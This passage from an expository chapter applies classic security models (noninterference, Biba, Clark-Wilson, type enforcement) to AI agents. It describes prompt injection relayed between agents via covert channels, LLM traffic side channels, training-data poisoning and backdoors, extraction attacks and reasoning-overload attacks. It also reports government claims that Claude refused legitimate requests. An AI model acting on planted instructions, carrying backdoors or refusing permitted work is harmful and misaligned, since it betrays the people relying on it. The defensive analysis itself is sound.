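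Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, supplied such a definition, which they called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does has any effect on what the second group sees. To make this exact, they treated the system as a machine that receives a sequence of commands, w, from various users. Let out(u, w) be what user u sees after the machine has carried out w, and let purge(G, w) be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. Then G does not interfere with u if, for every possible sequence w,

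out(u, w) = out(u, purge(G, w)).

A system is multilevel secure if, for every label x, the actions of users whose labels x does not dominate have no effect on what any user whose label x does dominate can see. For example, an Unclassified user must see exactly the same thing whether the Secret users have been working all morning or never logged in.

Many computers prevent anyone from changing a file while someone else is reading it, and this precaution fails the noninterference test. Suppose a Secret program opens an Unclassified file for reading, and an Unclassified program then tries to write to the file. The system refuses the write. If we delete the Secret program's command and run the sequence again, the write succeeds. The Secret program has therefore changed the result the Unclassified program gets, even though both programs obeyed Bell-LaPadula. By opening the file or leaving it closed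 at agreed times, the Secret program can send the Unclassified program a message one bit at a time.

The definition compares two runs, so watching a single run can't establish that a system satisfies it. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* says that outlawing certain behaviours is not enough to capture security, and that the usual method of refining a design step by step tends not to preserve it. Suppose a specification allows a program to answer after any delay between one and five seconds. A version that answers after one second when a secret bit is 0, and after five when it is 1, meets the specification but reveals the bit.

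Noninterference also has limits. Like Schell and colleagues before them, Goguen and Meseguer excluded the problem of users combining permitted information or drawing inferences from it. Their definition also covers only the outputs included in the description of the machine. Because it tests a machine by deleting secret users' commands, it protects what those users do, but not secrets that were in the machine from the start. A language model that acquired secrets in training, before the first command, could repeat them to every Unclassified user and still pass the test. Bell-LaPadula would at least forbid those users to read a file labelled Secret.

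In other respects the definition is too strict. It forbids a Secret program from publishing even a harmless average of Secret records. It also forbids sending encrypted messages over a network that outsiders can watch, because they would see traffic that otherwise wouldn't be there. In 1986 David Sutherland proposed a weaker condition, nondeducibility, which such a network can meet. It requires only that outsiders can never rule out any possible secret input. A system can meet this condition even though outsiders may be 99% sure what the secret input was.

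### Covert channels and their capacity

The file lock and the eight open files are both covert channels, which pass information through something that nobody designed for communication. Butler Lampson introduced the term to the open literature in 1973. Any resource that two programs share can become a covert channel. On a modern processor, for example, a Secret program can compute heavily to raise the clock speed for a 1 and sit idle to let it fall for a 0. An Unclassified program can read the signal by timing its own work, at several tens of bits per second.

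Designers rarely manage to remove every covert channel from a general-purpose computer, so they try to slow down the ones that remain. The Defense Department set a target of about one bit per second. A leak takes t = n/C seconds, where n is the size of the message in bits and C is the capacity of the channel in bits per second. The table compares the target with a channel of 50 bits per second.

| Secret | Size | Time at 1 bit per second | Time at 50 bits per second |
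|---|---|---|---|
| The minute the patrol boat left harbour | 11 bits | 11 seconds | Under a second |
| A 256-bit encryption key | 256 bits | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 5 seconds |
| A sentence of 60 characters | 480 bits | 8 minutes | 10 seconds |
| A 100-megabyte satellite image | 800 million bits | 25 years | 6 months |

The target therefore protects large images well but gives keys almost no protection, which is one reason the military stores keys in separate, special-purpose hardware. The minute of departure needs only 11 bits because a day has 1,440 minutes and 11 bits can distinguish 2,048 possibilities.

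AI weakens the protection for images too. An ordinary Trojan horse leaking a satellite photograph has to send the pixels, even if it compresses them first. A model that can interpret images could write "two submarines at the north pier, one with its hatch open" and send that in about eight minutes. A limit on capacity works best when the valuable information is bulky, and language models are especially good at summarising.

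### A leak from encrypted traffic

A covert channel requires a program that deliberately sends information, whereas a side channel lets an observer learn a secret from a system's normal behavior. Most language-model services have a side channel because they stream their answers, sending each word or fragment as soon as the model produces it. Standard internet encryption hides the content of each packet, but not its size or when it was sent.

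In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) measured how much encrypted traffic reveals about a conversation with a language model. They used a language model to generate 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version to the model being tested 100 times. They mixed these with about 11,700 unrelated questions and recorded the encrypted replies, then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing alone. They did this for 28 commercial models.

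The classifiers worked well on most of the models. The researchers projected that if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the target topic, an eavesdropper could pick out at least a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms for 17 of the 28 models. They extrapolated this from a much smaller test set and warned that real traffic is more varied. On the other hand, their classifiers improved with more data, and they did not test long conversations, which may reveal more.

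McDonald and Bar Or tried three defences: adding random padding to each packet, sending several fragments together, and inserting dummy packets. On a model that was especially hard to protect, each defence lowered the classifier's score by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points, from around 98% of a perfect score. Sending fragments in groups of five or more worked much better on most of the other models they tested. OpenAI and Microsoft added random padding after the researchers alerted them, and the researchers judged that this probably removed the practical risk from current attacks.

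The models in the study are now old, but any service that streams its answers has the same problem. Suppose the analyst's questions travel over an encrypted link that a foreign intelligence service can tap. The eavesdroppers can't read the questions, but a sudden run of traffic resembling earlier conversations about one harbour might alert them. A stronger defence is to send packets of equal size at a constant rate, whether or not anyone is asking anything. This uses a lot of bandwidth and slows the answers down, which is a serious drawback for a ship or a small unit with a weak radio link.

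### Two secure parts, one insecure whole

Even if each component of a system is secure, connecting them can create a leak. A standard example is an encryption device with two secret inputs, H₁ and H₂. The device generates a random bit r for each pair of input bits and combines all three using XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. It sends the result to an Unclassified output L and a copy of r to a Secret output H₃, so that cleared recipients can decrypt the message:

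L = H₁ ⊕ H₂ ⊕ r and H₃ = r.

On its own, the device is perfectly secure. Since r is random and outsiders never see it, L is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the inputs are. Now suppose an engineer connects H₃ to H₂. The connection runs from a Secret output to a Secret input, so it breaks no rule about labels. But H₂ is now equal to r, and XORing a bit with itself gives 0:

L = H₁ ⊕ r ⊕ r = H₁.

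The first secret input comes out unencrypted at the Unclassified output. The security proof relied on the inputs being independent of r, and the new wire made them depend on it.

Feedback of this kind causes most of the low-level trouble when people combine secure components. Several formal models guarantee that secure components make a secure system if there is no feedback. This is a problem for AI agents, which feed the result of each step into the next. Suppose one component replaces the names in a report with random code words and saves the key in a Secret file. Its output may be safe to release if nobody outside has the key. But if the agent later fetches the key file as background and asks the same component to make the text clearer, the names may reappear. An evaluator who tested the component only on reports would have had no reason to test it with its own key.

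The cascade problem arises when a chain of systems spans more classification levels than any system in it is fit to handle. The Pentagon's evaluation criteria of the 1980s graded systems by how well they resisted attack, and officials used the grades to limit the range of levels one system could handle. A system with the high grade B3 could generally hold information ranging from Unclassified to Secret, or from Confidential to Top Secret. No grade was high enough for a system to hold both Unclassified and Top Secret information.

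Suppose one B3 system serves Unclassified and Secret users, another serves Secret and Top Secret users, and a cable joins their Secret sides. Each system stays within its permitted range of classifications, and the cable connects equal labels. Yet an attacker who defeats both systems can move Top Secret information down to Secret in the second system, then to Unclassified in the first. The combined network spans a range that officials would not have allowed for either system alone.

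In a system built from AI components, the protection a second barrier adds depends on whether it fails independently of the first. Suppose an agent at Secret reads public web pages, and an agent at Top Secret reads the first agent's summaries. Bell-LaPadula permits both, because the information flows upward. An attacker could therefore plant an instruction in a web page to signal downward through any available covert channel, and that instruction could pass from one agent to the next without breaking a rule. If both agents run the same language model, wording that works on the first will probably work on the second.

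## The Biba and Clark-Wilson integrity models

Because Bell-LaPadula lets information move upward, it does not block instructions planted in a web page or false entries that an Unclassified program appends to a Secret file. In 1975 Ken Biba, also of MITRE, proposed a model to prevent this kind of corruption. It gives every subject and object an integrity level, and a higher level means that the data or program is more trustworthy.

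### Biba's rules

The strict version of the model has three rules:

- No read down: a subject may read an object only if the object's integrity level is at least as high as its own.
- No write up: a subject may alter an object only if its own integrity level is at least as high as the object's.
- No invoking upward: a subject may send commands only to subjects at or below its own integrity level.

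Biba's first two rules reverse the Bell-LaPadula rules, and the argument for them is the same. If subject s reads object P and alters object Q, then I(P) ≥ I(s) ≥ I(Q), where I is the integrity level, so anything s copies into Q comes from a source at least as trustworthy as Q. The third rule matters for AI agents because they act by calling tools. An agent may not call a tool that runs at a higher integrity level than its own.

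Biba also described less strict versions, in which integrity levels fall when data of different levels mix. Under the low-water-mark policy for subjects, a program may read anything, but its integrity level drops to the lowest level of anything it has read. What it writes afterwards can therefore be no more trustworthy than its least trustworthy source. If the analyst's agent starts at a high level and reads the news page, it can no longer change the drone's task list.

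Under the low-water-mark policy for objects, the agent could still change the list, but the list's integrity level would drop. A drone that accepts only high-integrity lists would then ignore every order on it, false or genuine, so the attacker could keep the drone on the ground but could not redirect it.

Earl Boebert of Honeywell and R. Y. Kain of the University of Minnesota reported in 1985 that policies with changing levels had seen little practical use, in a paper reprinted in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989). Administrators found these policies difficult, and a program could lose access to files it had created. For example, a program that created a high-integrity file and then read one untrustworthy document might no longer be able to edit that file.

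### Why integrity needs its own label

If a system uses its existing classification labels for both Bell-LaPadula and Biba, treating Secret data as more trustworthy than Unclassified data, every untrusted subject can read and write only at its own label. A Secret planning program, for example, can't read an Unclassified tide table. To let a subject read an object, Bell-LaPadula requires current(s) ≥ label(o), and Biba requires label(o) ≥ current(s). Both conditions hold only when current(s) = label(o). For appending, the two conditions are reversed, so the labels must again be equal.

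The idea behind using a single label for secrecy and trustworthiness was wrong, because the two vary independently. For example, a published tide table is public and very reliable, while a tip from an unknown informant may be Top Secret and false.

The solution is a two-part label, (C, I), where C is the usual classification level and compartments and I is the integrity level. Data may move from (C₁, I₁) to (C₂, I₂) only if C₂ ≥ C₁ and I₁ ≥ I₂. When a program combines sources, the result takes the lowest confidentiality label that dominates all of theirs (the join) and the lowest of their integrity levels.

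Suppose the analyst's system has three integrity levels: Low for data that anyone may have written, Medium for data that the command's own staff have assessed, and High for authorised orders and the software that handles them. The table shows the access an untrusted agent working at Secret/NORTH would have at each level.

| Object | Label | Agent at Low | Agent at Medium | Agent at High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
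| Saved copy of the news page | (Unclassified, Low) | Read | None | None |
| Informant's report | (Secret/NORTH, Medium) | Read | Read and write | Append only |
| Drone's task list | (Secret/NORTH, High) | Read | Read | Read and write |

The agent can read the news page only at Low integrity, where it cannot change the task list. This blocks the prompt injection attack that Bell-LaPadula allowed. In prompt injection, someone changes what an AI system does by planting instructions in material it reads. If the agent summarises the news page and the report together, the summary is labelled (Secret/NORTH, Low), so it is too secret for the partner's network and too untrustworthy for the drone.

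The rules also block useful work. An agent that can change the task list cannot read the informant's report, so it cannot send the drone to look for the boat the report describes. Somebody has to raise the integrity level of a decision based on Medium or Low information, which is called endorsement. Biba's model allows this only by exempting a program from its rules, just as Bell-LaPadula exempts trusted subjects.

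Boebert and Kain pointed out that Bell-LaPadula can enforce its labels even if every untrusted program is hostile, whereas integrity rules can't, because a hostile program could wait until a High subject runs it and then damage High data. The strict and low-water-mark policies therefore treat running a program as reading it, so that a High subject can run only High programs. Protection then depends on someone deciding correctly which programs deserve to be High. That decision is awkward when the program is a language model, because it learned from text that strangers may have written.

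### Clark and Wilson's transactions

Accountants had been dealing with endorsement for centuries. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that computer security had concentrated on the military's need for secrecy and neglected integrity, which mattered more to business. Their model controls which programs may change important data, and who may run those programs. It has four main parts:

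- A constrained data item is data whose integrity the system must protect, such as an account balance.
- An unconstrained data item is anything else, including whatever a user types in.
- A transformation procedure is a program that people have certified to take constrained data from one valid state to another.
- An integrity verification procedure checks that constrained data is valid and agrees with the outside world.

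The standard example of a valid change is double-entry bookkeeping, in which a payment leaves one account and enters another, and the computer carries out both halves or neither. If the data starts valid and every transformation procedure keeps it valid, it stays valid. This is the same induction as in the Basic Security Theorem, and it has the same weakness, because the guarantee depends on the definition of "valid".

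Bell-LaPadula's permissions apply to pairs of a subject and an object, while Clark and Wilson used triples of a user, a transformation procedure and the data it may change on that user's behalf. For example, a clerk with permission to update the accounts can do so only through the payment program, not with a text editor. The system must also authenticate users, log every transaction, and let only a security officer change the list of triples. A procedure must turn any unconstrained data it takes in into valid constrained data or reject it.

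The last main idea is separation of duty, which means dividing a task so that nobody can do harm alone. In a purchasing department, for example, one person requests the goods, another places the order, a third receives the delivery and a fourth authorises payment. The person who wrote the purchasing program should not use it.

### Two people approve a drone task

Applied to the analyst's drone, the model might work like this:

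1. The agent runs at Low and writes a draft task, which is an unconstrained data item.
2. The analyst reads the draft and runs a transformation procedure called Submit. It accepts only a search area, a start time, an end time and a choice of sensor, and rejects any area outside the drone's permitted zone. If the draft passes, it becomes a pending task, which is constrained.
3. A watch officer reviews the pending task and runs Approve. The procedure refuses if the same person submitted the task. Otherwise it adds the whole task to the drone's list.
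4. A verification procedure regularly checks that the log holds two different people's decisions for every task on the list, and that no two tasks need the drone at once.

The fixed fields make Submit simple enough to certify. Adding a free-text "notes" field would make Submit much harder to certify, because planted instructions could pass through the field to the next AI system that reads the task.

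Submit cannot check whether the search area contains anything worth seeing. An order to search an empty inlet is well formed, so the defence depends on the two people. Katzke and Ruthberg edited the proceedings of the October 1987 workshop held to test the model, where one group discussed how to judge such separation of duty. The group considered a separation adequate if no one person could cause harm, and wanted the people who could collude to have as little motive and ability to do so as possible. It ranked dual control, such as two people entering identical data, as the weakest form of separation.

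Two approvals of a drone task could easily be that weak. If the analyst and the watch officer both rely on the agent's summary, one planted sentence can mislead them both. The watch officer would do better to check the task against the informant's report or a radar track before seeing the summary. The group also suggested assigning people to duties at random and rotating them, so that nobody knows in advance who will handle the next step. This could work at a headquarters with a pool of watch officers, but not in a small unit with two people awake.

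Participants at the workshop called the model a useful first approximation that was neither complete nor entirely consistent. One gap they found is that valid data can become invalid without anyone changing it. If the patrol boat returns to harbour, the task of searching for it at sea becomes out of date, so the system also needs a procedure for correcting the list. Requiring two people to cancel a task would protect the list from a malicious insider, but it might leave the drone flying towards danger while someone looks for the second person.

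The participants working on assurance raised a more serious doubt about whether a series of well-formed transactions is itself well formed. Many of the experts present considered this the hardest part of the problem. For example, Submit and Approve might handle each task correctly, while ten approved tasks together leave a stretch of coast unwatched.

### Type enforcement and assured pipelines

Clark and Wilson's model needs an operating system that can force data through the right programs in the right order. Boebert and Kain, who were designing a secure computer at Honeywell, had already shown that integrity levels do this poorly. Their example was a printer for classified documents. A small program, the labeller, puts the classification at the top and bottom of each page, and an output program then sends the pages to the printer. They called this an assured pipeline. To trust it, one must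 show that no document can bypass the labeller, that nothing can alter the labels afterwards, and that the labeller chooses the right ones.

They tried every way of assigning integrity levels to the two kinds of data:

- If labelled and unlabelled pages have the same level, the rules can't tell them apart. A hostile program can strip the labels off, and the output program may print unlabelled pages.
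- If labelled pages have the higher level, the labeller has to read low-integrity data and write high-integrity data, so it needs an exemption from the rules. In their analysis, every stage of the pipeline would need one.
- If labelled pages have the lower level, the hostile program can alter them by writing down, so the labels are no safer than before.

Their alternative, type enforcement, has no ranking. Each running program belongs to a domain, each object has a type, and a table lists what each domain may do to each type. The printing pipeline needs only this:

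| Domain | Unlabelled pages | Labelled pages |
|---|---|---|
| User programs | Read and write | None |
| Labeller | Read | Read and write |
| Output program | None | Read |

A second table controls which domains may start which others. User programs may call the labeller, which may call the output program, but they may not call the output program directly. These tables only remove permissions. The computer first works out what the classification labels allow, then removes whatever the file's owner has not permitted, and finally whatever the table of domains and types leaves out. A forgotten entry therefore blocks access.

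The tables also make the proof of security easier to follow. The first one shows that only the labeller writes labelled pages and that the output program reads only those pages. The proof must still establish that the hardware enforces the tables, that the labeller picks the right labels, and that the output program does not change them. Boebert and Kain complained that earlier proofs had generally shown only that the labeller worked properly when called, and not that documents had to go through it.

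For the drone, the types would be drafts, pending tasks and approved tasks. The agent's domain could write drafts but would have no access to the other two types. Even an agent under an attacker's full control could therefore reach the task list only through Submit and Approve, though it could still write a persuasive draft.

Hoffman, Greve and Smith, in *Using Type Enforcement to Assure a Configurable Pipeline*, used the same technique for a mail guard, a device that filters email passing between networks. An administrator chooses the filters and their order, and type enforcement ensures that every message goes through them. *Security Anti-Pattern* (2008) explains that Bell-LaPadula provides no rules for traffic through a guard between coalition partners, because neither partner's network is the high side or the low side, whereas a table of permitted flows works for any two networks.

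The table becomes harder to manage as the system grows. With 200 domains and 500 types, it has 100,000 entries, and a designer has to think about how they interact. Some administrators run a system for a while, record what it does, and then forbid everything else. This is quick, but the resulting rules permit whatever the system did while it was being recorded, including its mistakes. This method suits AI agents poorly because they may use a different sequence of tools for each request.

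### Integrity levels in ordinary computers

Integrity rules eventually reached far more computers than Bell-LaPadula did, though usually in a weaker form. Microsoft's *mandatory integrity control in windows vista* described the 2007 operating system's integrity levels as a form of the Biba model. They were meant to limit the damage from malicious software that runs with the user's own permissions. Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control* lists four levels: low, medium, high and system. Most programs and files are medium, which is also the default for anything without a label.

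Windows kept the rule against writing up. In Vista, Internet Explorer normally ran at low integrity, so an attacker who took over the browser could not alter the user's documents. When the user wanted to save a file, a separate medium-integrity program called a broker handled the request, much as a transformation procedure would.

Microsoft dropped the rule against reading down. Programs with administrator rights commonly read settings and files that ordinary programs can change, and according to Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista*, existing applications would not have worked otherwise. Designers were supposed to run programs that handle untrusted data at a low level, or make them check the data first, but Windows did not enforce either practice.

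Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?* also explained why the company rejected the low-water mark. A program might have many important files open when it reads one untrustworthy file and drops to low integrity. Closing all the files at once would disrupt the program, but if they stayed open, other low-integrity programs could tamper with it and use its access to those files.

These were reasonable compromises for a home computer, where most files can't control the program that opens them. The missing rule matters more for an AI agent, because a language model may follow instructions in any text it reads. Windows integrity levels won't stop an agent running at medium integrity from reading a low-integrity web page and then rewriting the user's documents.

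The Windows levels also do little to protect confidentiality. The low-integrity browser could still read the user's files, partly so that people could upload photographs to websites. Microsoft's *SYSTEM_MANDATORY_LABEL_ACE* includes an optional rule against reading up. Vista applied this rule to the memory of running programs, which may contain passwords, but not to ordinary files.

Linux adopted type enforcement instead. The US National Security Agency built it into SELinux, which became part of the Linux kernel and later of Android. Linux distributions first used it mainly to separate services, so that an attacker who took over a web server did not also gain control of the computer's other services.

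Engineers of safety systems follow something like Biba's rules, often without using his name. A railway's passenger displays receive data from the signalling system but cannot affect it. Power grid dispatchers can see the state of the safety systems but cannot interfere with them.

Biba's rules need exceptions even in cars. A car's airbags are on a less critical network than its engine, but when they inflate, the car should switch the engine off in case of a fuel fire. That command travels from a lower integrity level to a higher one, which Biba forbids. Military vehicles need many more exceptions, because their most critical software has to act on sensor data that an enemy can influence.

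## Confidentiality, integrity and availability of a machine-learning system

Bell-LaPadula and Biba treat programs and data as separate, but a machine-learning model is both. Its weights, the numbers it acquires in training, are stored in a file that a thief can copy. They also determine what the model does, so changing the file changes the model's behaviour. The weights also retain traces of the training data. A loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability therefore has different consequences for each part of an AI system.

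| Asset | Loss of confidentiality | Loss of integrity | Loss of availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Outsiders read training reports, or learn that a particular report was among them | Someone plants or alters examples, and models learn the wrong behaviour from them | The owner can't retrain or correct the model |
| Weights | An enemy runs a private copy and studies its weaknesses | Someone changes the model's behaviour, perhaps only in rare situations | The file is missing, or the supplier withdraws permission to use it |
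| Prompts and retrieved documents | Outsiders read the analyst's questions and the reports her agent fetched | A planted instruction or a forged report steers the answer | The agent answers without a report it needed |
| Outputs | A summary reveals a secret to someone without clearance | A summary or a drone task is false | The answer arrives too late, or the model refuses to give one |
| Computing service | An intruder reads other users' work in the machine's memory | An intruder swaps the model for another | Nobody can get an answer |

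Damage to training data is unusually hard to repair because a false example affects the model's weights in ways that nobody can look up and reverse, as a clerk could with a false database entry. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that the only exact way to remove a record's influence is to retrain the model, either from scratch or from a saved earlier version. Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees.

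The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy that sorts attacks on machine-learning systems mainly by the attacker's goal. It keeps integrity and availability from the triad, and uses "privacy" for what security engineers call confidentiality. For generative models it adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system's outputs. Prompt injection appears under all four goals, because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel and an attacker can plant almost any instruction.

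### Extracting training data and stealing weights

Attackers can learn about training data without seeing the file that holds it. In membership inference, they work out whether a particular record was in the training set. If the record is a report from a quay, its presence alone may reveal that the army has an informant there. In property inference, they learn about the data as a whole, such as which stretch of coast most of the images show. In training data extraction, they get the model to repeat text from the training set.

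In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues measured how much of a book a model can repeat. They cut books into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, which are words or fragments of words. They gave a model the first half of each passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with the exact second half. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, had at least a 50% chance of doing so for 42% of the first Harry Potter book. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the figure was 0.13%.

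The difference is probably due to the many copies and quotations of Harry Potter on the web. An informant's report that appears once in a training set is more like the obscure novel. But summaries quote intelligence reports, and briefings quote the summaries, so a model may memorise the most important reports best. This affects what label a model trained on classified data should carry, as well as how to defend it.

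The weights themselves can leak in two ways. A thief can copy the file, or can query the model many times and use the answers to reconstruct part of it or train an imitation. The file's size helps the defender against slow channels. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, which would take about 35,000 years to leak through a covert channel running at one bit per second, although an employee could copy it to a portable drive in a few minutes.

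Stolen weights also make other attacks easier. In the NIST taxonomy, an attacker with full knowledge of a system can mount white-box attacks, which are the strongest kind. An enemy with a copy of a targeting model could test thousands of camouflage patterns against it in private, so a loss of confidentiality could later lead to a loss of integrity in battle.

### Poisoning, backdoors and misleading inputs

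Poisoning means corrupting a model's training data, or the model itself, before anyone uses it. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that changes the model's behaviour only when a particular trigger appears, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests are likely to miss a backdoor because testers don't know the trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of a model's training data. Under that assumption, large models would be safer, because even a tiny share of their data is an enormous number of documents. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and used proportionally more data for the larger ones. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set to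 make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the text's perplexity, or how improbable the text is. A rise of 50 meant a noticeable breakdown, and the successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

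The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share in two other experiments. In one, the researchers continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (gave the finished model some extra training) so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

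These results do not show that 250 web pages could corrupt the model on a classified network today. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that companies apply before release, and further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Their models were also small by current standards. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, so a backdoor that made an agent leave one boat out of its summaries might need more examples.

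The gibberish attack also shows how the triad's goals overlap. The researchers called it a denial-of-service attack, which implies a loss of availability, while the NIST taxonomy lists backdoors in generative models under integrity and privacy. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the attacker damages the integrity of the weights and the user then loses the output whenever the trigger appears. An enemy who could get the trigger phrase into a document that the analyst's agent reads could choose when she loses the agent's help.

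Under Biba's low-water-mark policy, a model trained on the open web would get the lowest integrity level even if more than 99.999% of its data was clean. This is strict, but the attack worked on the largest model even though its training data was that clean. Averaging the trustworthiness of the sources would have missed the attack.

The policy also puts nearly every general-purpose language model at the lowest level, so it doesn't help a buyer choose among them. It does suggest limiting what a model's outputs can do, as the Submit and Approve procedures do for the drone. Vassilev and colleagues similarly suggest treating models as untrusted components and designing the rest of the system to limit the harm from outputs an attacker controls.

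In an evasion attack, someone changes a model's input, often in a way that people would not notice, so that the model misclassifies it. The training data and the weights stay the same. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and made image classifiers label stop signs as speed limit signs. The military equivalent might be a pattern on a boat's deck that makes an image classifier label the boat a fishing vessel.

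Defences against these attacks come with much weaker guarantees than the Bell-LaPadula rules do. An engineer can prove on a laptop in seconds that a set of access rules preserves the *-property. According to the NIST taxonomy, no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and engineers adopt most defences because they seem to work in practice, though a new attack may defeat them.

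### Overload, and rules that never require an answer

The familiar attack on availability is to flood a service with requests. Attackers can also target an AI model more subtly by sending it inputs that take far more computing than others. The NIST taxonomy calls this an energy-latency attack.

Models that reason at length before answering are especially exposed to attacks on availability. In *OverThink* (2025), Abhinav Kumar and colleagues hid puzzles in documents that a model would read while answering a question. The model worked on the puzzle as well as the question and still gave a suitable answer, so the user would notice only a delay or a larger bill. Across four reasoning models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, the attack increased the amount of reasoning by up to 18 times on one standard set of questions and up to 46 times on another. If every request required 46 times as much reasoning,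 a server bought for 46 analysts could support only one, and a ship at sea couldn't rent another server.

Bell-LaPadula does not stop such a document from reaching a Secret network, since information may flow upward. More fundamentally, the model contains no requirement that anyone ever gets an answer. Consider a system that starts with nothing open and refuses every request:

1. The set of current accesses, b, is empty at the start, and since the system grants nothing, it stays empty.
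2. The simple security property, the *-property and the discretionary security property are all conditions on the accesses in b. If b has no members, none of them can violate a condition.
3. Every state is therefore secure, and so is the system.

A machine that refuses every request is secure under Bell and LaPadula's definition, and so is its opposite, McLean's System Z, which grants every request. The machine that refuses everything also satisfies Biba's rules and noninterference. It satisfies noninterference because users see only refusals of their own requests, whatever anyone else does.

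Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Bell-LaPadula's rules are safety properties, and a machine that does nothing can satisfy them. A liveness property is also too weak for a military user, because an air-defence crew needs its radar picture within a second or so. In the 1980s Virgil Gligor proposed defining denial of service by a maximum waiting time. Bell-LaPadula doesn't measure elapsed time, so it can't express such a limit.

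An evaluator who counts only violations will favour whichever system refuses the most. Anyone testing an AI agent on a classified network should also record how many legitimate requests it completes and how long they take.

### When a supplier's model is no longer an option

A model can also become unavailable without an attack, because its supplier can withdraw it or a government can exclude the supplier. In either case, the analyst's agent can no longer use the model it ran on the day before.

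The removal of Anthropic's models from the Pentagon's systems is the largest case so far. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline on 27 February 2026, and the department confirmed on 5 October that it had stopped using the company's products, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC story republished by MyJoyOnline. People familiar with the work told the BBC that the department had still been using Anthropic's Claude the week before, for intelligence analysis and in operations against Iran. A department spokesperson also confirmed in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* that the department had stopped.

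The change took more than seven months, partly because Claude was built into the Maven intelligence system. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University, a former defence official, told the BBC that such models can be painful to remove once integrated. The old model kept running while its replacements arrived, so the department had time to prepare, which it would not have had if the service had stopped in a day.

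On 27 August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic under a statute that defines supply-chain risk by what an "adversary" might do. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government under a different statute, which covers what "any person" might do. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second court distinguished the first ruling without rejecting it.

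Both sides' arguments involve the triad. The government was concerned about availability because a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and lead to deaths. As evidence, it said that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation under its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The court found the concern reasonable. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* summarizes the legal test as whether a supplier could deny, disrupt or limit functions the government considers necessary.

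The government was concerned that Anthropic could compromise the software's integrity by manipulating it. The government dropped a claim that the company could alter its version of Claude after deployment, but the court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals. Anthropic argued that the designation violated its constitutional rights and that the law required malicious intent, which the government had not found. The dissenting judge agreed that the law required such intent.

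Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* that a bipartisan group of former officials supported a rehearing, warning that the ruling would threaten every defence contractor. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

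The triad can't settle whether the Pentagon or Anthropic was right. When a model refuses a request because of its supplier's restrictions, the supplier can say it has prevented misuse, and the military user can say a service it needs has become unavailable. NIST's definition of misuse depends on restrictions set by the system's owner, but the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who should set them.

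*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, proposes a way to reduce dependence on commercial suppliers. The state would own the software that sends tasks to models, enforces limits, keeps logs and records human approval. Commercial models would connect to this software through a common format, so that one could replace another. The state could also keep a model at a fixed version, since even a helpful update can change the model's errors or which tasks it refuses. The paper proposes checking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

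Keeping several models ready creates a security risk that they do not discuss. Each model is another set of weights that may contain a backdoor, and an agent that can switch between models is only as trustworthy as the worst one it may use. Testing one model also provides little information about the next. Vincent reported Michael as saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than either. Models that differ so noticeably in use probably also make different mistakes.

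### Rating a system on each goal

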